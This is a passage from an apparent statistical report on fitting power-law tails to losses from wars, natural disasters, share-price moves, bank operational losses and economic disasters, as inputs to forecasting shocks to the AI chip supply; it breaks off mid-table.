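Setting the threshold too low includes losses that don't follow the power law, which biases the estimated exponent, while setting it too high discards useful data. Maximum likelihood can't be used to choose the threshold, because changing the threshold changes which losses are being fitted.

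Clauset and colleagues try each observed value as the threshold and fit an exponent to the losses at or above it. They then calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|,

where S(x) is the share of those losses that are no larger than x, and P(x) is the share that the fitted power law predicts. They keep the threshold with the smallest distance. To get the chance that any loss in the record exceeds x, the analyst multiplies the fitted tail by the share of losses that reached the threshold:

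P(X > x) = (n_tail/n) × (x/x_min)^(−a).

Raising the threshold in the example from 10 to 40 leaves five losses and gives a tail exponent of 0.80. The chance of a loss above 1,000 is then 0.5 × 25^(−0.80), or 3.8%, down from 5.0%.

The method is objective but can discard useful data. In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) studied data that followed a power law over their whole range, so the best choice was to keep all of them. In about a quarter of large samples, the method discarded more than a quarter of the data. The variance of the estimated exponent was 88% larger than with all the data, and the typical error was 37% larger. Confidence intervals that ignored the choice of threshold were too narrow, and nominal 95% intervals missed the true exponent more than 8% of the time.

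Observations tied at the threshold cause further trouble when the data are whole numbers, such as deaths or months. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Tiandong Wang (2026) tested a version of the method that can keep only some of the tied observations. The data were 3,440 lists of how many links each point in a network has. In 9.9% of the lists, changing how many tied observations were kept at the same threshold was enough to move the tail exponent across 2, and so to change the variance from finite to infinite. For one network of co-authors, searching a narrower range of thresholds lowered the exponent from 6.05 to 3.02.

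*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 methods for choosing the threshold and finds none entirely satisfactory. It applies many of them to 139 years of summer rainfall in Padua. Methods designed for power-law tails, most of which use the Hill estimator, gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres for the daily rainfall expected to be exceeded once a century. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method gave 146. Most distributions change gradually from their ordinary range into their tail, so there is often no correct threshold. Reporting the chance of a large loss estimated at several thresholds is therefore safer than relying on one.

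### Testing the fit

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data. The estimate depends on the losses only through their geometric mean (*Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, 2012). Ten identical losses of 46.6 would give the same exponent of 1.65 as the ten in the example, although nobody would think they came from a power law.

Clauset and colleagues therefore test the fit with a bootstrap, which compares the real data with many artificial samples:

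1. Fit the power law to the real data and record the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
2. Generate an artificial sample of the same total size. Each value comes from the fitted power law with probability n_tail/n, and otherwise from the real losses below the threshold, picked at random.
3. Fit a new threshold and exponent to the artificial sample, and record its distance from its own fitted curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial samples with a larger distance than the real data.

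The third step is essential for a fair comparison: the curve was fitted to the real data, so each artificial sample needs its own fitted curve too. Estimating the p-value to within ε takes about 1/(4ε²) artificial samples, or 2,500 for an accuracy of 0.01.

Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the data have not ruled the power law out. This reverses the usual use of p-values, where researchers hope for a low one so they can reject a hypothesis they doubt.

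Passing the test is weak evidence in a small sample. For the ten losses, with the threshold fixed at 10, the distance is 0.10. A sample of ten would fail only if the distance reached about 0.3, so the power law passes easily, but many other curves would too. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to about 100 values from a lognormal or an exponential distribution also passed on average.

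### Comparing the power law with its rivals

The final step is to ask whether another distribution fits better. The analyst fits both to the losses above the threshold and adds up the differences in log-likelihood:

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)].

If p₁ is the power law, R is positive when the data favour it and negative when they favour the rival. Since R could differ from zero by chance, Clauset and colleagues use Quang Vuong's test, which compares R with its expected random variation, √n times the standard deviation of the individual differences. In this test, a low p-value means the sign of R is reliable, and a high one means the data can't separate the two distributions. The test has to be modified when one distribution is a special case of the other, for example when comparing a pure power law with one that has an exponential cutoff.

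In the ten-loss example, the power law fits better than the exponential, with R = 6.2 and p = 0.09, just under the usual limit of 0.1. The lognormal fits very slightly better than the power law (R = −0.07), but the difference is not meaningful (p ≈ 0.8).

The choice between the lognormal and the power law still matters a great deal for extreme losses. The fitted lognormal gives a 3.8% chance of a loss above 1,000, not far from the power law's 5.0%. For a loss above 100,000, the chance is about 1 in 2,700 under the lognormal and 1 in 400 under the power law. Ten losses are too few to tell which is right, and a much longer record might not be enough either.

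Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected followed power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, but the team found the power law truly convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Even there, the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). The tests ruled out the lognormal for just one data set, the sizes of files downloaded from the web.

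Their data on American blackouts are the closest to a shock that could affect AI. Of 211 blackouts between 1984 and 2002, 59 affected more customers than the chosen threshold of 230,000. The tail exponent was 1.3, with an uncertainty of 0.3, and the power law passed with p = 0.62. But comparisons with the lognormal (p = 0.68) and the exponential (p = 0.23) were both inconclusive. Because the exponential has a much thinner tail, these 59 blackouts are too few to show reliably that the tail is even heavy.

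The amount of data needed to tell whether a power law holds depends on the true distribution. In simulations by Virkar and Clauset (2012), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, fewer than about 200 observations were enough to decide correctly against a power law when the data came from a particular lognormal. When the data came from a power law, about 20,000 were needed to decide in its favour. Even large datasets can contain too few extreme events. Pisarenko and Sornette analysed nearly 5,000 earthquakes in *Characterization of the Frequency of Extreme Events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, but at most 20 departed from the fitted tail, which was too few to choose between the proposed explanations.

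An analyst may not need to determine which distribution is correct. Several distributions may give similar estimates for losses only slightly larger than those in the record. For much larger losses, the analyst should report the estimates from every distribution that the tests don't reject, or have a reason from outside the data for preferring one.

### Binned and rounded losses

Historical sources often give losses only as ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. Virkar and Clauset calculate the probability that a power law assigns to each range, then choose the exponent that makes the observed number of events in each range most likely. This avoids replacing ranges with their midpoints, which would imply more precision than the sources provide.

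Wide ranges need not make the estimate of the exponent much worse. If the source for the ten losses recorded only that seven lay between 10 and 100 and three between 100 and 1,000, the density exponent would be 1.64 with a standard error of 0.22, almost the same as from the exact figures. Wide ranges reduce precision more when tails are thinner, because most losses then fall into the first range or two. With density exponents above 3, ranges that grow by powers of ten can require nearly eight times as many observations as ranges that grow by powers of two. At 1.65, Virkar and Clauset's formula implies only about 18% more.

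Grouping data into ranges weakens tests of the power law more. Clauset and colleagues rejected the power law using exact data on Californian earthquakes. Virkar and Clauset grouped the same earthquakes by powers of ten and could no longer reject it (p = 0.18), and the density exponent rose from 1.64 to 1.82. A power law may therefore pass the test only because grouping hides the curvature that would have ruled it out.

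Whole numbers need a smaller adjustment. If they result from rounding, the analyst can replace x_min in the formula with x_min − ½, which is accurate to about 1% when the threshold is at least 6. Ignoring the rounding can badly distort the estimate at low thresholds. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues using whole numbers and a threshold of 1, the continuous formula estimated a density exponent of 4.46 when the true value was 2.5.

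### Missing losses and Bayesian fitting

Small losses are the most likely to be missing from a record, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. If the losses of 12 and 15 had gone unrecorded, the estimated tail exponent would fall from 0.65 to 0.54, and the estimated chance of a loss above 1,000 would rise from 5.0% to 8.3%. To avoid this problem, analysts can either raise the threshold until the record above it is complete, which leaves fewer losses to fit, or model how losses go missing.

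Bayesian methods are well suited to this. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of the unknown quantities are, updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution, and averages forecasts over the posterior instead of relying on a single best estimate. For the ten losses, with a prior that treats every doubling of the tail exponent as equally likely, the chance of a loss above 1,000 is 7.3%, compared with 5.0% from the best estimate alone. The chance of a loss above 100,000 is 0.9% instead of 0.25%. Uncertainty about the exponent raises these chances because a slightly heavier tail increases them more than a slightly lighter one reduces them.

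In *Estimating the Number of Casualties in the American Indian War*, Gillespie (2017) used a Bayesian model to estimate each side's casualties between 1776 and 1890, counting people who were killed, mortally wounded or captured. The records covered 1,232 engagements with US casualties and 1,297 with Native American casualties, but they omitted many small skirmishes, and some counts were obviously rounded. On the Native American side, 126 engagements had five recorded casualties, while 69 had four and 51 had six.

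Gillespie assumed that the true casualties in each engagement followed a power law starting at one. An engagement with w casualties entered the records with probability

1 − exp(−λ − μ(w − 1)),

which rises towards 1 as w grows. The model then added random counting errors and a chance that the recorder had rounded to a multiple of five. Gillespie estimated all these quantities together, including λ and μ, which control how many engagements are missing.

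Both sides had density exponents of about 2.1, or tail exponents of about 1.1. The records captured an estimated 46% of engagements with a single US casualty but only 1% of those with a single Native American casualty. Gillespie estimated total casualties at about 12,000 for the US side and 60,000 for the Native Americans. An earlier power-law study by Jeffrey Friedman, which did not model the rounding, estimated 12,000 and 53,000.

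The estimate of total Native American casualties depends heavily on the model. Gillespie estimated that 20,551 engagements caused Native American casualties, which would mean that about 94% of them are missing from the records. That estimate rests largely on the assumption that the power law continues down to a single casualty. When Gillespie replaced the power law with a lognormal, the estimate of US casualties hardly changed, but the median estimate of Native American casualties rose to around a million. He attributed this to the perhaps unreasonable flat priors he had used for the lognormal. So many engagements were missing that the recorded data could not correct for those priors.

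## What the record of wars shows

Wars have a longer record than almost any other shock that could disrupt the world's chip supply. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, began the statistical study of that record in the 1940s. He claimed that the sizes of wars, measured in deaths, follow a power law, and that wars start at random times but at a steady average rate. The formula 1 − e^(−λT), which gives the chance of at least one shock in T years, makes the same assumption about timing.

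Richardson grouped the conflicts since 1820 by death toll, in powers of ten. Cederman's *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (2001) lists 188 conflicts with about 1,000 deaths, 63 with about 10,000, 24 with about 100,000, five with about a million, and two, the world wars, with about ten million. On average, each tenfold increase in deaths divides the count by about three. A power law with tail exponent a would divide it by 10^a, so a is about 0.5 and the density exponent, a + 1, is about 1.5. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports that Richardson found a much steeper density exponent of 2.4 for smaller quarrels, from murders up to about 1,000 deaths.

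### Clauset's test of Richardson's claims

Clauset (2018) tested both claims in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, using the Correlates of War database, a standard academic list. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), a chapter that restates the results, the data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths per war range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War, about 2,100 times the median. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years.

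Using the fitting procedure from the previous section, Clauset found that a power law fits wars with at least 7,061 deaths. That threshold leaves 51 wars, and the fitted density exponent is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test easily, with p = 0.78. The steady random rate passed narrowly, with p = 0.13 against a limit of 0.1.

The tail exponent is therefore 0.53, which is very low. About 30% of the wars that reach any given size above the threshold go on to reach ten times that size, and 9% reach a hundred times that size. The mean would be infinite if the power law held for arbitrarily large wars, but the world's population limits the deaths in any war.

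### The chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War

Clauset estimates a 43% chance of at least one war this deadly in a hundred years. At a constant rate, the chance per decade is

1 − (1 − 0.43)^(1/10) = 5.5%.

He also expresses the risk as one such war every 161 years on average, which gives a slightly higher 6.0% per decade. The fitted power law gives a lower figure. Multiplying the rate of new wars by the share above the threshold and the chance that one of those is large enough gives

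(1/1.91) × (51/95) × (16,634,907/7,061)^(−0.53) = 0.0046 per year,

or 4.5% per decade.

These estimates are close to one another, but they all depend heavily on one event, the Second World War. Clauset's simulations draw war sizes at random from the historical list, in which one war in 95 was that deadly. At one war every 1.91 years, a century contains about 52.4 wars, so the chance of at least one that deadly is 1 − (94/95)^52.4, or 43%. The power law also uses data from the other large wars, but its exponent is uncertain. Moving the exponent by two standard errors in either direction, with the threshold fixed, changes the chance per decade from 4.5% to 1.5% or 13%.

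### How long a lull must last

Since 1945 there have been few very large wars between states, and none between the major powers on the scale of the world wars. The historian John Gaddis called this period the "long peace". If it reflects a real fall in risk, estimates for the next decade that are based on the older record may be too high.

Clauset defines a large war as one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Such wars started about every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, and every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939. Only five started from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain these changes, he simulated many histories, keeping the wars' actual starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the whole list. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, and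 about 11% contained a burst of large wars like that of 1914–1939.

The 62% is the chance of such a lull at any point in the record, which is the right figure for someone who noticed the lull first and then looked for an explanation. For someone who had an independent reason to expect a change around 1940, the right figure is the chance of a lull in that one period. Large wars occurred at an average rate of 24 in 181 years, so a given 64-year stretch would contain five or fewer about 15% of the time. That is more suggestive of a change, but still well above the usual 5% threshold.

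Clauset then extended the simulations into the future, assuming large wars continued at the slower post-war rate. The lull would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In Nautilus' *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a model that included who fights, where and why might shorten the wait somewhat.

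A long wait partly reflects the test's limited ability to detect a change. If the density exponent rose from 1.5 to 1.7 after 1945, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, wars that killed more than a million people would become a quarter as common. But the standard error of an exponent estimated from fifty wars is about 0.1, so the change would be only twice the standard error and researchers could easily miss it.

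### Evidence for a decline

In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue that the Correlates of War list of interstate wars is a poor basis for judging whether war has declined. For the nineteenth century, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised the states on both sides. As a result, it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and leaves out the first Opium War. Its first entry is from 1823, after the Napoleonic Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline.

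They used a different database, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil wars fought by regular armies along front lines. The table compares the number of wars after 1950 with the number expected if the earlier rate had continued. The last row applies the same method to their counts of the largest wars.

| Soldiers killed in action | Wars per year, 1800–1950 | Expected, 1951–2011 | Actual, 1951–2011 | Chance of so few |
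|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 | 1.34 | 82 | 49 | below 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 0.65 | 40 | 28 | about 3% |
| More than 100,000 | 0.07 | 4 | 4 | about 62% |

Wars in general became much less frequent after 1950, but the very large ones did not. Only four very large wars were expected, though, so even a halving of their true rate would be almost impossible to detect. Spagat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence becomes more ambiguous as they exclude smaller wars. For wars of all sizes, their Bayesian estimate of the probability of a decline was 91% with a prior based on 1800–1950 and 79% with one based on 1900–1950.

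The team also questions whether the power law should be preferred to other distributions. When they repeated Clauset's fit, they got nearly the same exponent, 1.51, and the power law again passed. But a lognormal fitted the large wars equally well, and the power law was only weakly preferable to an exponential. They then compared many distributions over the whole list of wars. A generalized gamma, a flexible distribution with three parameters, ranked first, and the power law ranked eleventh. The ranking is somewhat unfair, since Clauset applies the power law only above 7,061 deaths. The tie with the lognormal is a bigger problem for forecasts of wars larger than any since 1945.

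### Deaths and deaths per head

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same wars, depending on whether they count deaths or divide them by the world's population. In the Project Mars data, annual deaths in action after 1950 were almost one and a half times those of the nineteenth century, but as a share of world population they were less than half the nineteenth-century rate.

Deaths per head approximate the chance that a random person dies in battle, while absolute deaths measure how large wars become. If the distribution of absolute sizes never changed, population growth alone would reduce deaths per head. The Second World War killed about 781 soldiers per 100,000 people then alive. In a world of 7.9 billion, a war with the same number of deaths would kill about 211 per 100,000, and matching the original rate would take almost 62 million battle deaths.

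Two of the three *After the Hemoclysm* researchers had earlier tested for a change using deaths per head and a list of 574 wars that included civil wars. With 1945 as the dividing year, the evidence favoured a decline but never reached significance at the 5% level. With 1950, they rejected "no change" for a wide range of war sizes. The year matters because two of the largest wars, the last phase of the Chinese civil war and the Korean War, began between 1945 and 1950, so the later dividing year puts them in the earlier period. Leaving out civil wars weakened the result, probably because fewer wars remained, and using absolute deaths instead of deaths per head removed most of it.

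Even the favourable version gives little evidence about whether the risk of the very largest wars has changed. Two of the 362 wars up to 1945 killed at least as large a share of humanity as the First World War, and none of the 212 later wars did. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of seeing none would have been (1 − 2/362)^212, or 31%.

Critics can object that a year chosen after looking at the data favours one conclusion. Spagat and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the Korean War taught the United States and the Soviet Union that trying to overturn the status quo was very dangerous, and that it introduced the idea of a deliberately limited war. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns restraint between two rivals and may not apply to every later confrontation.

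### Letting the data choose the dates

Fagan and colleagues did not choose a break year in advance. They used changepoint analysis, which divides a chronological list of events into segments with different distributions. The algorithm searches for the division that best describes the data, with a penalty for each extra break to prevent it from splitting the list at every random fluctuation.

Most existing methods for detecting breaks work poorly on heavy-tailed data. The researchers tested them on artificial lists of 600 values in which the density exponent changed from 2.05 to 2.55 halfway through, and most failed to find exactly one break. A method that assumes no particular distribution, run with two different penalties, gave the best results. The researchers placed most confidence in breaks that appeared under both penalties.

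This method found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second when applied to absolute deaths in the full Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars. Adjusting for population added possible breaks in 1883 and 1994. Kristian Gleditsch's revised list of wars gave broadly similar results, with further possible breaks around 1840 and in the mid-1930s. Across all their analyses, the team found evidence of changes around 1910 and 1950, and possibly in the 1830s and 1994. An earlier study by Nils Lid Hjort, which allowed only one break, put it at 1965.

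The breaks around 1910 and 1950 suggest that the first half of the twentieth century was unusually violent, but they don't show that the years since 1950 are safer than the nineteenth century. The method uses only the order of the wars, not the time between them, so it can detect a change in their sizes but not in how often they start. A distribution can also change without any change in its extreme tail, where there are few observations.

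### The case for an unchanged risk

Clauset argues that if the process that generates interstate wars changed after 1945, the change was too small to show up clearly in the number and size of the wars so far. He accepts that there is substantial evidence that forces such as alliances, trade and democracy reduce the risk of war, but points out that all of them can be reversed.

Clauset leaves out civil wars because they have different causes from interstate wars and include relatively few very large ones. Adding them would enlarge the sample but mix two distributions. He also does not divide the size of wars by world population, because that assumes everyone contributes equally to violence, wherever they live. Under that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Clauset thinks population is relevant to the size of wars, but not in such a simple way.

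Both sides could be right, since ordinary wars could become rarer while the risk of enormous ones stays the same. The disagreement also affects a forecast less than the uncertainty about the exponent does. In the Project Mars data, wars of all sizes started about 40% less often after 1950. If the same reduction applied to the largest wars, the chance per decade of one as deadly as the Second World War would fall from 5.5% to about 3.3%.

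### Exponents from different datasets

Studies of war report density exponents from about 1.5 to 2.5. Many of the differences arise because the studies measure different things. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records individual events within wars, such as a battle or an attack. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) has estimated battle deaths for each year of a conflict, so researchers can study how wars grow.

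| Data | What the exponent describes | Density exponent | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson's list | Deaths in whole conflicts, above about 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlates of War | Deaths in whole interstate wars, above 7,061 | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Event data, such as Uppsala's | Deaths in single events within a war | about 2.5 | about 1.5 |
| PRIO | Yearly changes in the intensity of civil wars | about 2.1 | about 1.1 |

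Only the exponents for whole wars bear directly on how large a war could become. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) gives a range of 1.5 to 1.7, depending on the dates and types of war. Cederman fitted a straight line to a log-log plot of the Correlates of War data for 1820–1997 and found a lower value, a tail exponent of 0.41. This method is less reliable than maximum likelihood.

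Event data need careful cleaning. About 10% of Uppsala's entries, and 36% of those for the Angolan civil war, combine several events into one, such as all the deaths in a month. Spagat and colleagues found that removing these entries raised the p-value of the power law for Angola from 0.14 to 0.81. Another database recorded ten deaths whenever the true number was unknown, which produced an artificial spike at ten.

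The lower exponent for whole wars is compatible with the higher one for events. The same team simulated 1,000 wars, giving each its own number of events and its own event exponent, drawn from a bell curve centred on 2.5. They added up the deaths in each war and fitted power laws to samples of 100 wars, which gave exponents clustered between 1.5 and 1.7. If every war had the same event exponent and a similar number of events, the far tail of the war totals would have that same exponent. The exponent for whole wars is lower because wars vary, and a few have both many events and an unusually high share of deadly ones.

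### How wars become large

Cederman proposed that wars spread the way avalanches do on a sandpile. Stress builds up as grains fall steadily onto the pile. Most slides are small, but a few involve much of the pile. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and it can produce power laws without any special cause for the largest events.

In his computer model, 900 small states occupy a square grid. A state attacks a neighbour when it has roughly 2.2 times the neighbour's forces on their shared border, and a winner absorbs the territory it conquers. After 500 rounds, 66 states remain in a fairly stable balance. A new military technology then spreads slowly and lowers the required advantage by 10%. Most of the resulting wars stay local, but some conquests upset the balance elsewhere and start a chain reaction.

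The first run produced about 20 wars and a tail exponent of about 0.36, close to the 0.41 that Cederman found in the historical data. But the exponent depended on the size of the technological change, and reached 0.75 when the change was only 5%. The model measures a war's size by how many pairs of states fight and for how long, not by deaths. It shows that a chain reaction could produce something like Richardson's power law, but not that real wars grew this way.

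*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how individual wars become large. A war could do so by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. Duration accounts for only about 15% of the variation in size. Using PRIO data for 1946–2008, the team divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. The result was often exactly one, partly because the database sometimes spreads a total evenly over several years. Otherwise, large increases were about as common as large decreases. In any further year of war, the fighting had a 10% risk of becoming about twice as deadly and a 1% risk of becoming at least ten times as deadly.

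Civil wars tended to become less intense once they passed about 500 deaths a year. Interstate wars showed no such tendency, perhaps because states can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. A simulation using the historical lengths, starting intensities and yearly changes in intensity closely reproduced the sizes of civil wars without any fitted parameters. Without escalation, it produced too few wars of intermediate size.

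The evidence for interstate wars is weaker, because only 18 in the PRIO data lasted long enough to show a change from one year to the next. To match the historical sizes, the team borrowed the yearly changes from civil wars, multiplied the starting intensity by 20 and let escalation happen twice as fast. With these adjustments, escalation can explain the largest interstate wars, but other adjustments also fitted. The difference between the two kinds of war supports Clauset's decision to analyse them separately.

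### From battle deaths to chip factories

The most useful finding for an AI forecaster is that a war's early size is a poor predictor of its final size. With the tail exponent of 0.53, an interstate war that has already killed 10,000 soldiers has about a 30% chance of killing 100,000 and a 9% chance of killing a million. With an exponent of 0.7, the top of the range for whole wars, the chances are 20% and 4%. A forecast of a conflict over Taiwan should therefore include a substantial chance that a limited clash becomes far larger, even if both governments intend to contain it.

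These figures count deaths, which are a poor guide to lost chips. Even a real fall in battle deaths might not mean that factories are safer. Spagat and colleagues discuss researchers who attribute part of the fall to better military medicine, which saves wounded soldiers but doesn't protect buildings.

The rate of wars is also hard to apply to chip shocks. The average of one new interstate war every 1.91 years covers the whole world, and most of the wars in the record took place before advanced chips existed. The 5.5% chance per decade of a war as deadly as the Second World War is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a chip shock, since a much smaller war in the right place would be enough to cause one. To estimate that chance, an analyst needs evidence about how likely a war is in the few places that make advanced chips, and how well the factories, ports and power supplies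 there would survive it.

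## What disaster, financial and economic losses show

Battle deaths are a poor measure of damage to an industry, but researchers have also fitted power laws to deaths in natural disasters, moves in share prices, banks' losses from fraud and error, and falls in national output. The tail exponents range from about 0.5 to more than 4, so some imply an infinite mean while others imply a finite mean and variance. Much of this spread comes from what researchers chose to measure. For instance, two studies of national output estimated very different exponents from versions of the same data.

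### Deaths and damage in natural disasters

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) covers 16,295 disasters between 1900 and 2013 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. Its maximum likelihood estimates of the density exponent are about 1.51 for earthquakes, 1.65 for storms and 1.48 for all disasters together, including floods, droughts, epidemics and transport accidents. The tail exponents are one lower, at about 0.51, 0.65 and 0.48. A tail exponent of 0.51 implies that about 31% of the earthquakes that kill more than 1,000 people kill more than 10,000. If the power laws had no upper limit, the mean death toll would be infinite in all three cases. For wars of all kinds, the tail exponent was 0.63, close to Clauset's 0.53 for interstate wars.

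At least one of the quoted errors is too small. For wildfires that killed more than 50 people, the paper gives a density exponent of 1.51 with an error of 0.01. An error that small would require about 2,600 such fires under the usual formula, (α − 1)/√n. The database contains only 146 wildfires, which killed 3,665 people in total. At most 73 of them could have killed more than 50 people, so the error should be at least 0.06.

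Chatterjee and Chakrabarti also report no goodness-of-fit test and no comparison with a lognormal. The record contains three times as many natural disasters for 2000–2009 as for 1980–1989, and they think better recording probably explains part of the increase. If earlier compilers missed many smaller disasters, the tail will look too heavy, although high thresholds, such as 5,000 deaths for the pooled data on all disasters, reduce this problem.

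Damage measured in money often has a similar tail. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list tail exponents of around 0.7 for some windstorm losses, 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, 0.6–0.7 for nuclear power accidents and about 1 for fire losses in a Belgian reinsurance broker's data. For earthquake losses, seismic theory gives a range of 0.6 to 1.5. Chen and Wang were looking for cases in which the mean may be infinite, so their list is not a representative sample. The standard Swiss solvency test for insurers assumes exponents between 1 and 2 for most major kinds of damage.

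### Large moves in share prices

A financial crash would affect AI mainly through investment. Share price changes provide far more data than disasters and have thinner tails. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* uses every trade in three major US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. Relative price changes between 2 and 100 standard deviations followed a power law, with a tail exponent of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. Pan and Sinha, in *Inverse cubic law of index fluctuation distribution in Indian markets*, found an exponent near 3 for both one-minute and one-day changes. *Multivariate Distributions in Non-Stationary Complex Systems II* (2024) gives an exponent slightly above 3 for 479 stocks in early 2014.

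With an exponent of 3, the mean and variance are finite, and a move ten times as large is a thousand times as rare.

*Financial Return Distributions* (2021) summarises one explanation, from Xavier Gabaix and colleagues. They proposed that trading volume has a tail exponent of 1.5 and that prices move with the square root of volume. The rule for converting between units, a/c, then gives price moves an exponent of 1.5/0.5 = 3. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) describes another explanation, in which investors copy one another. When a price rises, some of them buy because they suspect that others have private information.

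*Financial Return Distributions* disputes that the exponent of 3 is universal. Individual stocks have exponents between 2.5 and 4, and many other assets have different exponents or no power-law tail at all. A move ten times as large is about 300 times as rare with an exponent of 2.5 and 10,000 times as rare with an exponent of 4.

The time scale is a bigger problem for AI forecasts. These exponents describe moves over minutes or a single day, but a loss of funding would have to last for months to delay many data centres. A long crash is many bad days close together, and the exponent for one day does not measure how often bad days cluster.

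### Banks' operational losses

Operational losses arise when a bank's procedures, staff or systems fail, or when outside events damage it. They range from the cost of small processing errors to the $6 billion that Société Générale lost through fraudulent trading. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli (2004) analysed more than 47,000 operational losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. He fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the largest losses in each of eight business lines.

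*Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) reports a shape parameter ξ above 1 in six of the eight business lines, which means that the distributions fitted to those six have an infinite mean. The estimates range from 0.85 in asset management to 1.39 in commercial banking, corresponding to tail exponents of 1.18 and 0.72. One line with an infinite mean is enough to make the mean of a bank's total losses infinite, because the heaviest tail dominates the sum. Cirillo and Taleb note that *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) drew attention to the consequences for risk management, which it called the "one loss causes ruin problem".

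The evidence is weaker than a count of six in eight suggests. Cirillo and Taleb say that ξ was significantly above 1 in three lines, while Chen and Wang say it was in only two. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) relies on such models but says nobody can be sure that any real data come from one.

Pooling losses from many banks may also make the tail look heavier. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, cite evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite mean but an infinite variance, whereas the mean of pooled losses may be infinite. Banks of different sizes have different loss distributions, and mixing them could thicken the tail, much as variation between wars lowers the exponent for whole wars. Some shared databases also record only losses above a high minimum, such as $1 million, so large losses are overrepresented.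 A few losses can also decide the result, since five freak losses in a sample of 5,000 can ruin a direct estimate of the loss that one in a thousand exceeds.

In *Discussion on the paper "Evidence, Estimates and Extreme Values from Austria"* (2014), Moscadelli later warned that maximum likelihood estimates of the generalized Pareto distribution can be unstable when the threshold changes. He was commenting on another researcher's study of more than 42,000 losses, and advised checking how quickly the tail of each business line's losses converges to the generalized Pareto form before relying on it.

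Cirillo and Taleb's more basic objection is that a bank cannot lose more than its entire value, so the true mean loss must be finite. The limit does not show up in the data because almost all losses are far below it. Chen and Wang accept that money is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit better and because the average of a real sample may keep rising as the sample grows. They add that imposing a limit can give "varying or even misleading results". The two positions are compatible, because losses can behave over the observed range as if their mean were infinite even though the true mean is finite. Any estimate of the expected loss then depends heavily on where the analyst puts the limit.

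### Barro and Jin's economic disasters

Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, estimated the tail for whole economies. Their annual data begin between 1870 and 1914, depending on the country, and end in 2006. They measured each fall in consumption or GDP per person from peak to trough, even if it took several years, and counted falls of about 10% or more as disasters. They found 157 GDP disasters in 36 countries and 99 consumption disasters in the 24 countries with suitable data. The average fall was slightly over 20% and lasted about three and a half years. Each country had a 3.8% chance per year of entering a disaster, or about three disasters per century.

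An economy cannot lose more than 100% of its output, so an unlimited power law cannot describe the percentage fall directly. Barro and Jin therefore transformed each proportional fall b into

z = 1/(1 − b),

the ratio of normal output to output in the disaster. A 10% fall gives z = 1.11, a 50% fall gives 2 and a 90% fall gives 10. As b approaches 1, z grows without limit, so a power law in z never predicts a fall of more than 100%. If z has tail exponent a, the share of falls above b₀ that also exceed b is

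[(1 − b)/(1 − b₀)]^a.

With a = 4, the value Barro and Jin emphasise, the share of falls above 10% that also exceed 50% is (0.5/0.9)^4, or 9.5%.

But the exponent of 4 applies only to the largest disasters. When Barro and Jin fitted a single power law to all the disasters, the exponent was above 6 and the fit predicted too few very large falls. They then fitted two power laws that meet at a cutoff estimated from the data. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and its last two rows apply the fitted exponents.

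| | Consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Single power law: tail exponent | 6.27 (4.96–8.12) | 6.86 (5.56–8.48) |
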